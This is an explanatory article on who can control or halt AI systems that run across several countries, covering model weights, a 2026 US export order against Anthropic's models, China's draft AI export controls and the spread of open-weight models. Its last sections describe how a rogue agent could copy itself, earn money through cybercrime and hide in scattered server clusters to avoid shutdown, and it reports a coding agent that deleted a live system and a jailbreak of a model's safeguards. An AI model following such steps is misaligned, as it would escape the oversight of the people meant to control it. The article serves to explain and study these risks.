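# Control over AI systems spread across countries and rival powers

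## What controlling an AI system in several countries involves

Control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the ability to steer what it does, including by halting it. A company may develop a system in one country, run it on machines in several others and sell access to customers in still more, so that no single government has authority over all the people and equipment involved. Control is harder when two of those governments are rivals, or when someone has copied the system without permission. Who could stop the system then depends partly on law and diplomacy, and partly on what an AI system physically consists of and where its parts are.

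### What has to stop

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program that has learned from data how to turn inputs into outputs. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a set of files that cost almost nothing to copy, and running one copy takes a tiny share of the hardware used to produce it. Anyone with the weights and enough compute (the chips and data centres needed to train or run a model) can run the model without its developer's help.

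Developers differ in whether they release a model's weights. A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet without receiving the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Many people may therefore have their own copies of models with abilities that only a few companies can host today, and fairly soon.

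An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it carry out many steps of a task by itself. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, divides an agent into hardware, a model with software to direct it, a memory, and the connections and money that let it act. These parts can be in different countries. For example, the directing software may run on an office computer in one country, call a hosted model in another for each step of reasoning, and edit files on a server in a third.

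To stop such an agent, someone has to cut off something it needs and cannot replace: unload the model, cut the power or the network, end the directing program, or cancel the accounts it uses. Cutting off the model works only if the agent has no other model to turn to. Access to the model is currently a strong point of control over the most capable agents because, as Bollinger and colleagues point out, their reasoning passes through a small number of cloud providers. An agent that runs entirely on local machines with its own copy of the weights doesn't depend on those providers, and outsiders see much less of it.

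Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists the physical things an out-of-control system would depend on: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. It would need all five to operate globally, but some of them might be enough to keep it running locally. This equipment is usually on some state's territory, where that state's government can act on it. But switching a machine off does not erase its disks, and Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start up again once the emergency measures ended.

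### Four meanings of control

The word "control" covers four acts that are easy to confuse. Cutting off users means refusing requests from a person, a company or a whole country while the model keeps running for everyone else. Changing a model's behaviour means retraining it, giving it new instructions or filtering its inputs and outputs. Halting every running copy requires knowing where the copies are. Preventing new copies means guarding the weights, or denying chips to people who already have the weights.

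Who can do these things depends on who holds the weights and the machines.

| How the model is held | Cut off users | Change behaviour | Halt every running copy | Prevent new copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | Developer, or the cloud company serving the model | Developer | Developer, together with any cloud companies it uses | Developer, while the weights stay secret |
| Open-weight | Each operator, for its own users only | Each holder, for its own copy only | Nobody alone; each state can act on its own territory | Nobody fully; download sites and chip suppliers can slow the spread |
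| Installed in a foreign data centre, with no outside connection | The customer | The customer, with updates from the developer | The customer or the state where the data centre stands | The customer and supplier, as far as the hardware protects the weights |
| Stolen | The thief | The thief | The thief, or the states where the machines stand | Nobody fully; chip suppliers and host states can limit the hardware |

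Even the top row is less simple than it looks, because many developers rent their servers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, a help page from Amazon's cloud business, models on its Bedrock service run in accounts that the models' developers cannot enter. In June 2026, a US order, since withdrawn, led the developer Anthropic to disable two models. Anthropic relied on AWS to carry out the decision, asking it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to Dawn's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 models after US order*.

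When a model's weights are open, each holder fully controls their own copy, but nobody controls every copy. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a determined person can still find it elsewhere or use a copy saved earlier. The host of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. Holders can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

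Closed models now run in foreign data centres too. Google sells its Gemini models for installation on customers' premises, and SiliconANGLE (2025) listed several Singapore government agencies among the early adopters. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. In the connected version, Google manages the software on the customer's own hardware. The other version runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no outside connection. Google says it cannot shut this version down remotely, DataCentreNews UK reported. The customer still needs Google for newer models and replacement equipment. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* similarly finds that such products often change how a country depends on US companies without ending that dependence. This dependence gives Google leverage that works only slowly, because withholding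 a newer model would not stop the one already running.

Someone who steals a model's weights can do everything the holder of an open-weight model can do and has every reason to hide it, so the developer may not know how many copies exist. Developers can mark weights with a hidden pattern to recognise a copy later, but nobody has yet found a way to make the mark reliably survive changes to the model. A rival may not need the weights, because it can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one and reproduce much of its ability. This is called distillation, and halting every copy of the original would not stop the new model.

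### Making rules abroad and enforcing them

Lawyers separate a state's right to make rules about conduct from its right to enforce them. The right to make rules can extend well beyond the border. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two common grounds for this right. A state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there, and it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they operate. Enforcement jurisdiction, the right to carry out orders by force or official act, normally ends at the border unless the other state consents. For example, the US government may tell a US company what to do with its servers in Norway, but it would need Norway's consent to send US marshals to disconnect them.

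A government that wants something done abroad therefore uses its power over what the company has at home, such as its managers, bank accounts and licences. This gives an advantage to the home state, the country whose law governs the developer, and also to the country where a cloud company has its headquarters. To see how far such influence might reach, Richardson and colleagues collected public records on 775 data centre projects outside the United States, some of them still at the planning stage. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value, which the researchers used as a rough proxy for computing capacity. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which made up 5% of the value, probably an underestimate. Both US and Chinese companies operated projects in five countries, including Norway and Saudi Arabia. The figures are rough because the records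 end in the third quarter of 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value.

A legal claim over a data centre also does not guarantee control of it. Several governments may claim authority over the same building, and according to the same study, whether any of them can exercise it depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. The state hosting the machines that run a given copy has police and power lines at its disposal, but may lack the knowledge or the wish to use them. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, international law arguably obliges states to take care that agents on their territory do not harm people elsewhere. The article acknowledges, however, that no central body enforces such duties and that divisions often paralyse the UN Security Council.

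### An escaped agent and a rival's agent

Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. They distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control without any system working to undermine it.

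If a government copies another country's model and runs it for its own purposes, the developer and its home state have lost control, but the system is still under someone's control, because its operators can switch it off and choose not to. An agent that has escaped everyone's control, often called a rogue AI, is also a danger to its host, so even a hostile government has some reason to help. Dealing with an escaped agent is largely technical work: finding the copies, disconnecting them, wiping the disks, and blocking self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself or of another model on another machine. A government facing a system that a rival runs on purpose has to rely instead on bargaining, sanctions, deterrence and the defence of its own networks. Giving the rival a list of machines running copies would be useful after an escape, but if the rival is running them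 deliberately, the list would mainly show it how much the sender can see.

Real cases may be less clear-cut. Someone could instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less of it. An agent can also do damage without escaping. Bollinger and colleagues think the nearer danger is that an agent with a legitimate job inside an institution will go beyond what its operators intended. They cite a December 2025 incident in which an AWS coding agent, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. In such a case, the institution can still switch the agent off if it notices in time. If the institution were a rival's ministry or army, foreign governments might be unable to tell an accident from deliberate policy, and the rival might be too embarrassed to explain.

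### An example with four countries

Suppose a developer in country A licenses a model's weights to a firm in country D. The firm runs agents on the model and rents servers for them in C and in B, which is a rival of A. The servers in B belong to a company from B, and those in C belong to the local branch of a cloud company headquartered in A. The agents start breaking into other firms' computers, and A's government wants them stopped.

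A can order the developer to end the licence, withhold updates and explain the model's weak points. None of this halts a copy, because the agents do not use the developer's servers. A's best option is probably to order the cloud company to close the firm's account in C, since the company has its managers and much of its property in A. If C's law forbids the shutdown, the company will have to disobey one of the two governments.

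A can only request help from the other governments. C could send officials to the data centre. D has none of the machines but may be the most useful partner, because the firm there holds the passwords and could stop the copies in both B and C within minutes, unless the agents have changed the passwords. B could agree to help, refuse, ask for something in return, or switch the agents off and quietly keep the weights.

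A cannot reach the machines in B, any backups on them, or copies on machines that nobody has reported. A cyberattack or a military strike might reach some of these, but A's right to regulate its own developer would not make either one lawful. A's control also depends heavily on how the firm obtained the model. If the agents had relied on a model hosted in A, a single order to the developer would have stopped them, at least until the firm connected them to a different model. A would have had less control over a model with open weights, because there would have been no licence to cancel.

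There are four views on who could stop an AI system that runs in several countries. The first is that the developer's home state keeps control, because it can compel the developer. The second is that control ends once copies run on machines abroad, regardless of the home state's law. The third is that rival powers can keep control only by agreement, since each hosts machines that the other has no power over. The fourth is that states should rely on their own strength rather than a rival's help.

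The disagreement depends on three factual questions: whether AI agents can keep running without their developer, whether one government can stop them on another country's machines, and whether the United States and China would shut systems down together if necessary.

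## The view that the home state keeps control through the developer

A government can control an AI system without finding its servers if it can give orders to the company that runs them. The most capable models are hosted, so a request from a user in Brazil or Japan has to go through machines that the developer owns or rents. There are also few developers, and the leading ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are based in the United States. US officials can therefore stop one of these models in every country by giving the company an order, without acting abroad or asking another government for consent.

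The case is stronger if open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months, because a dangerous new ability will then usually appear first in a model that one company can switch off. The home state would have those months to make the developer fix the model and to warn the people it might harm.

In June 2026 the US government used this power for the first time.

### The order of 12 June 2026

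On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners working on defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

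The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

A single letter to one company had made Fable 5, a leading model, unavailable worldwide in an evening. The shutdown extended to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three are US companies, so nobody had to persuade a foreign operator to cooperate.

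The order also cut off some of the people best able to repair the model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at the leading US laboratories at up to 70%. A home state that relies on the developer's expertise in an emergency would have to exempt these people from such an order or vet them beforehand.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

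The Commerce Department relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Anthropic's letter meant it needed a licence to export the models to any country, or to release them to any foreign person anywhere. The bureau had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

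The US government had never enforced export controls against an AI model before. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in 2025. Weights fit the law fairly well, since sending them abroad transfers the technology itself. But a foreign user of a hosted model never receives the weights, and US export law has traditionally treated remote use of software as a service outside its scope. As Rozenshtein points out, the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access to controlled technology under the law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

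Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the difficulty of treating access to a model as an export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department could answer that a user who asks enough questions can distil the model into a new one, so access eventually amounts to release. The essay replies that the deemed export rules exclude compiled software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

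Rozenshtein suggests that the government could also control particular answers from a model, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, because those answers might themselves be controlled technology. But the letter named the two models and did not identify any controlled answers. The letter also cited a provision on military intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

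Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the order on 23 June. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and its compliance does not settle whether the order was lawful. This legal uncertainty would matter more in a long dispute with a developer determined to keep a model running than in the first hours of an emergency, when a company is likely to obey and contest the order later.

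### How dangerous Fable 5 was, and how the order ended

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account. He said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which he described as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

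According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers had only prompted the model to find some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic also showed the research to the security expert Katie Moussouris. According to Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA, the prompt amounted to asking the model to fix faulty code, which defenders do every day, and Moussouris concluded that the order harmed US cybersecurity.

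Almost all the published technical detail comes from Anthropic or from an expert whom Anthropic approached. The government may have known more than it disclosed. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the order did little to hinder attackers, because they could have got the same help from a model that was still running.

On 26 June the Commerce Department approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also refuses more harmless requests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to Anthropic's security commitments, which were to give government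 testers earlier access to new models, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. The US government had therefore used its power to halt a model to change both the model's behaviour and the developer's practices.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". The settlement covered only these two models, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* warns that any laboratory could face a similar order over a future one. The threat may already have had some effect. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a small group of approved organisations. The firm also noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on users' nationality. With that data, Anthropic might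 be able to comply with another order without cutting off Americans.

### What developers can do by themselves

A developer can shut people out without a government order. It can ban accounts, refuse connections from whole countries, or revoke credentials, such as the secret keys that customers' programs use to identify themselves. Revoking a key stops an agent the next time it calls the model for a step of reasoning. All of these measures depend on knowing who is behind an account, which is often hard to find out.

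According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), the leading US developers had different policies on access in summer 2026. Anthropic limited access in mainland China and Hong Kong. OpenAI also restricted access in both places, but served some Chinese-owned companies where it believed it could enforce its protections. Google allowed use in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation.

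Companies can get round such rules legally. US export law did not stop Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent from buying AI services from OpenAI and Google, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. Companies can also get round the rules by deception. Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges to distil its Claude models. OpenAI suspended some users affiliated with Alibaba over similar suspicions.

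The Atlantic Council compares this with the spyware trade, where sellers have long set up companies in other countries to escape export controls. After Israel restricted its exports, the Israeli firm QuaDream used a subsidiary outside the country to reach European customers. The Council wants developers to check who ultimately owns their customers, and governments to track executives from one company to the next. Such checks would make evasion harder, though someone with a clean record could still open an account for someone else.

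These loopholes weaken a ban on particular users much more than they weaken a general shutdown. A subsidiary in Singapore cannot use a model that the developer has withdrawn from everybody. The home state can therefore rely more on a general shutdown than on selective bans, but a shutdown also cuts off its own citizens and allies. Nor can a shutdown undo distillation that has already happened.

### China's draft export controls

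China is the home state of most of the other leading developers, and on 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but excludes access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Chinese developer could keep serving foreign users over the internet, but it would need a licence to install a restricted model in a foreign customer's data centre.

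玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough to make a model restricted: more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, more than two trillion parameters (weights), or abilities among the top ten in the world. Training on data the state classes as "important" also makes a model restricted, and training on "core" data would rule out its export altogether. The draft would also ban the export of high-performing agents designed mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

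The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases would need a licence, but the government would grant it almost automatically. 荣 (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, applies these rules to individual models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. The controls cover ERNIE 5.0, whose weights are secret, but not the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the world's top ten, but the controls do not cover it either, because its developer has published the full weights.

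For closed models, the draft's boundary roughly matches the limit of what Beijing could later enforce. Beijing can order a company in China to switch off a service, but it can't switch off a copy in a foreign customer's data centre, so it wants to decide before the copy leaves. The draft exempts published weights, which nobody can call back. Beijing's last chance to stop an open-weight model is just before publication, and an almost automatic licence would give it notice of the release but little control over it. Licensing could become stricter. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

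The US government's June order tried to control who could ask a model questions from abroad, while the draft from China's commerce ministry expressly leaves such remote use alone. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the company's registration under the new procedure, announced in October, did not give it its first access to foreign markets. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Until final rules take effect, exporters have to register certain transfers in advance.

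A dispute over the start-up Manus showed that a home state can block the sale of a company that has moved abroad. Manus developed an AI agent in China, then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025. That December the US company Meta announced that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion. China had no police powers in Singapore, but in April 2026 its investment authorities prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again. 荣 argues that the case helped bring about the October draft.

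### The developer as a risk to its own government

A developer may refuse its own government, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. Anthropic's contracts did not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and it refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

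On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to reject Anthropic's challenge to the designation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk. The government had argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself such a risk. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

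The appeals ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

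The case supports one part of the home-state view. The US government took seriously the idea that a developer keeps some power over a model after a customer starts using it, and two judges upheld the government's decision to exclude Anthropic as a supplier. But the judges were reviewing a purchasing decision, and accepting the risk as a reason to exclude a supplier does not establish how much Anthropic could do to a model inside a military network. The dispute also weakens the assumption that a developer will do what its government wants. Washington made Anthropic withdraw a model in June, but earlier in the year it had failed to make Anthropic permit uses the company objected to. A government may find it easier to make a developer stop a model than adapt it, because adapting it takes the willing work of skilled people.

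If the US military sees a risk in depending on a US company's AI model, a foreign government that buys the same model faces a larger risk, because it also has to worry about Washington's power over the company.

### What the order could not reach

The June order was an easy test of the home state's power. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. Anthropic had kept the weights secret and obeyed within hours. The cloud companies were American, and no rival government is known to have had a copy of the model.

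If one of these conditions had been missing, the same letter would have achieved less. It would not have stopped a stolen copy, a downloaded one, or one installed in a foreign data centre with no outside connection.

The order also did not apply to other developers' models. The US government could have sent similar letters to OpenAI and Google, but it has no similar power over a company in Beijing or Hangzhou. Rostoum describes Chinese models as entirely beyond the reach of US export controls and expects many of them to match Fable 5 within months. US restrictions on advanced chips may slow Chinese developers, but they do not disable models those developers have already trained.

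The order is good evidence that a particular hosted model can be stopped by its home state. It is much less reassuring about an ability that several models share, since an agent's owner could keep the agent running by replacing Fable 5 with another model. If Kimi K2.7 could do what had alarmed the government, stopping that ability would have required a Chinese company's cooperation, and even then anyone who had downloaded the weights would have kept them.

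### Whether using the power drives users away

Critics of the order argue that a home state weakens this kind of control each time it is used. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who make the case most fully, argue that when Washington shows that access to a model can end overnight, foreign governments and businesses learn that depending on US AI is risky and look for alternatives that Washington cannot switch off. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and run it. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, a US defence contractor, urged customers to consider open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

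Graylin and Rosenwasser read the three releases as responses to the order. The marketing may well have been, but leading models take time to develop, so these must already have been in development. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the order, and lower prices are an obvious alternative explanation. OpenRouter's data also leaves out customers who go directly to a developer. The figures show that substitutes are popular, but not how many users left because of what happened in June.

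Supporters of the home-state view can reply that changing supplier may not bring independence. A company that moves from a US-hosted model to a Chinese-hosted one swaps one home state for another, and the Chinese government has been considering limits of its own. To escape both, the company has to run its own copy, which means paying for hardware and perhaps accepting a weaker model. Many businesses may decide that avoiding a small chance of another interruption is not worth that expense. And if a model were about to cause a catastrophe, stopping it would be worth losing some foreign customers.

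This reply is more convincing if governments use the power rarely and by known rules. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models based on outside assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for the same reason. The June order had neither standards nor a defined process. The government gave no public explanation at the time, acted against a company it was already fighting in court, and reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Foreign customers therefore could not tell what would trigger the next order.

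Better rules would reassure ordinary businesses more than they would reassure a foreign army, a security service or a company that expects sanctions. The last three worry about Washington using its power lawfully and on purpose, so they have the strongest reason to run their own copies, even if those copies are weaker. They are also among the users the US government would most want to be able to stop.

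## The view that control ends once copies run abroad

Running a copy of a model takes only its weights and hardware. Once both are in another country, the developer cannot stop the copy by shutting down a server or closing an account, and the developer's government has no one within its borders to order to stop it. People who hold this view would say the June 2026 order worked only because Fable 5's weights had stayed on servers that US companies controlled.

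Some who hold this view expect the host state to lose control too. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, a system that could reliably copy itself might escape human control permanently, because shutting down servers would no longer work. This is a much stronger claim. The home state loses the ability to shut the system down as soon as the weights and chips are abroad, but the host state loses it only if it can't find or stop the copies.

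Weights can leave a developer's hands in three ways: the developer publishes them, somebody steals them, or an AI agent copies a model without permission.

### Published weights

In 2024 Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later, reportedly because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media reported that the model had spread too far for anyone to realistically remove it from the internet.

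A takedown doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and any of those people can upload the model again. Changing the licence doesn't help much either. A licence is permission to use the files, and some common ones, such as Apache 2.0, are expressly irrevocable. Even a developer that can withdraw permission has to find and sue anyone who ignores the withdrawal, perhaps in a country whose courts have little interest in the case, and the files keep working in the meantime.

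Modified versions add to the difficulty, because recalling a model would mean finding all of them as well as the original copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how people modify and redistribute open models in many stages, often across several countries, and counts thousands of versions deliberately retrained to disable the safeguards. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) found more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face in March. By August Alibaba put the number above 300,000.

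China's government has already lost this kind of control over the output of Chinese AI models run abroad. Its rules on AI content apply to services offered to the public in China, and Chinese developers train their models to comply. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* points out that a foreign operator with the weights can bypass or alter those restrictions. Deeper biases may remain in the model, so a developer can still have some influence over a copy it cannot stop.

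Beijing does control the next release. According to The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column on the October draft, the government is making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so. If it did, foreign users would be left with ageing models, a real loss, but they could keep running them.

### How widely people use Chinese open-weight models

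*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook US models in total downloads in summer 2025 and had 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for US models. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own, higher figure of more than 3 billion downloads of its models in six months.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve all its customers from that copy. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Many of these models can run on a good personal computer. Kimi K3, by comparison, has over two trillion parameters.

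OpenRouter's figures measure use more directly, in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The service handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of the nine most used models were Chinese and accounted for 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were from the US and accounted for 19 trillion. A year earlier the service handled about 7 trillion tokens a week, and only one of the top nine models was Chinese.

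US companies are also shifting to Chinese models. These models received 4.5% of US companies' OpenRouter tokens in the first half of 2025 (Quartz, 2026), and the share had reached a record 58% by mid-July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Price is probably the main reason. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that open Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top US ones.

However, OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, which most US businesses don't do. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites spending data from customers of Ramp, a payments company. In July 2026, only 6.1% of the businesses that spent money on AI paid for a platform serving open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's share was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%. Some substantial businesses have switched. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen for document review that it used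 to do with Claude, and the legal technology firm Harvey built its newest model on Kimi K3.

Neither Beijing nor Alibaba can switch off the model that Thomson Reuters now runs, but Washington could order Thomson Reuters to stop using it. In this case, control has passed from the home state to the host state. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, July 2026) proposed using that power in advance, by requiring cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models had passed US safety tests before hosting them. This rule would cover most businesses, because they rent their computing power, but it would not stop someone from running a saved copy on their own machine. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that as of October the US government had not imposed a general ban on these models, although several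 agencies forbid them on government systems.

### Stolen weights

Thieves could take a country's best model abroad, even if its developer never meant to publish it. If a model's weights fill 10 terabytes, a connection carrying one gigabyte per second can move them in under three hours. An insider might not need the network. In 2023, somebody leaked Meta's first Llama model online for anyone to download, though Meta had offered it only to approved researchers.

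US officials often accuse Chinese companies of stealing AI models, but the best-documented accusations concern distillation, which does not involve taking the original weights. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the government could sanction foreign models built on stolen US technology, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*. Zhou reports that as of October the government had not put any open-weight developer on the Entity List over these accusations. The list restricts what US firms may sell to the organisations on it.

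The consequences of a theft depend largely on who steals the weights. An intelligence service would probably keep them in a few guarded data centres, since every further copy makes discovery more likely and gives someone else the same advantage. Control of the model would then pass from the home state to the thief's government. A criminal group might sell or publish the weights, and then nobody could recall them. In either case, the home state would lose its months of warning about dangerous new abilities.

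### Agents that copy models themselves

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, was an early source of the idea that an AI agent might spread by itself. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to make money, use it to get more computing power, and install the agent's own weights and supporting software on new machines. METR left the ability to steal weights out of the definition because it wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone else had leaked or stolen them. It returned to the subject in November 2024, under the name "rogue replication".

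In this scenario, the agent first needs a model it can run outside its developer's control. A leading closed model would have to copy its weights out of the company or recreate them, and might then need specialised hardware, as *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes. An agent built on an open-weight model does not need to steal its weights, and every model that completed that paper's replication tests was publicly available. An agent could also copy only its instructions and memory and keep sending requests to a hosted model, but the developer could still cut it off.

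Next the agent needs an income, which could come from freelance work or cybercrime. It uses the money to rent servers or to pay people to buy chips for it. Each new copy can earn money to pay for more copies. Some copies might improve the software they run on, retrain themselves or try to train a successor.

To avoid being shut down, the agents would spread across many small clusters, perhaps dozens or hundreds, in rented server space or ordinary offices. Each cluster would have its own accounts and security, so that investigators who found one would learn little about the others. If the police closed a cluster, the rest could pay to replace it.

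All this takes sustained work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* estimated in 2025 that an agent would have to complete tasks that take a person weeks, while GPT-5, then a leading model, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* says the length of task that agents can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow from GPT-5's level at its release in August 2025 to about 37 hours, nearly a working week, by December 2026. This is only an extrapolation from software tasks, and an agent that has to stay hidden for years would need to succeed much more than half the time.

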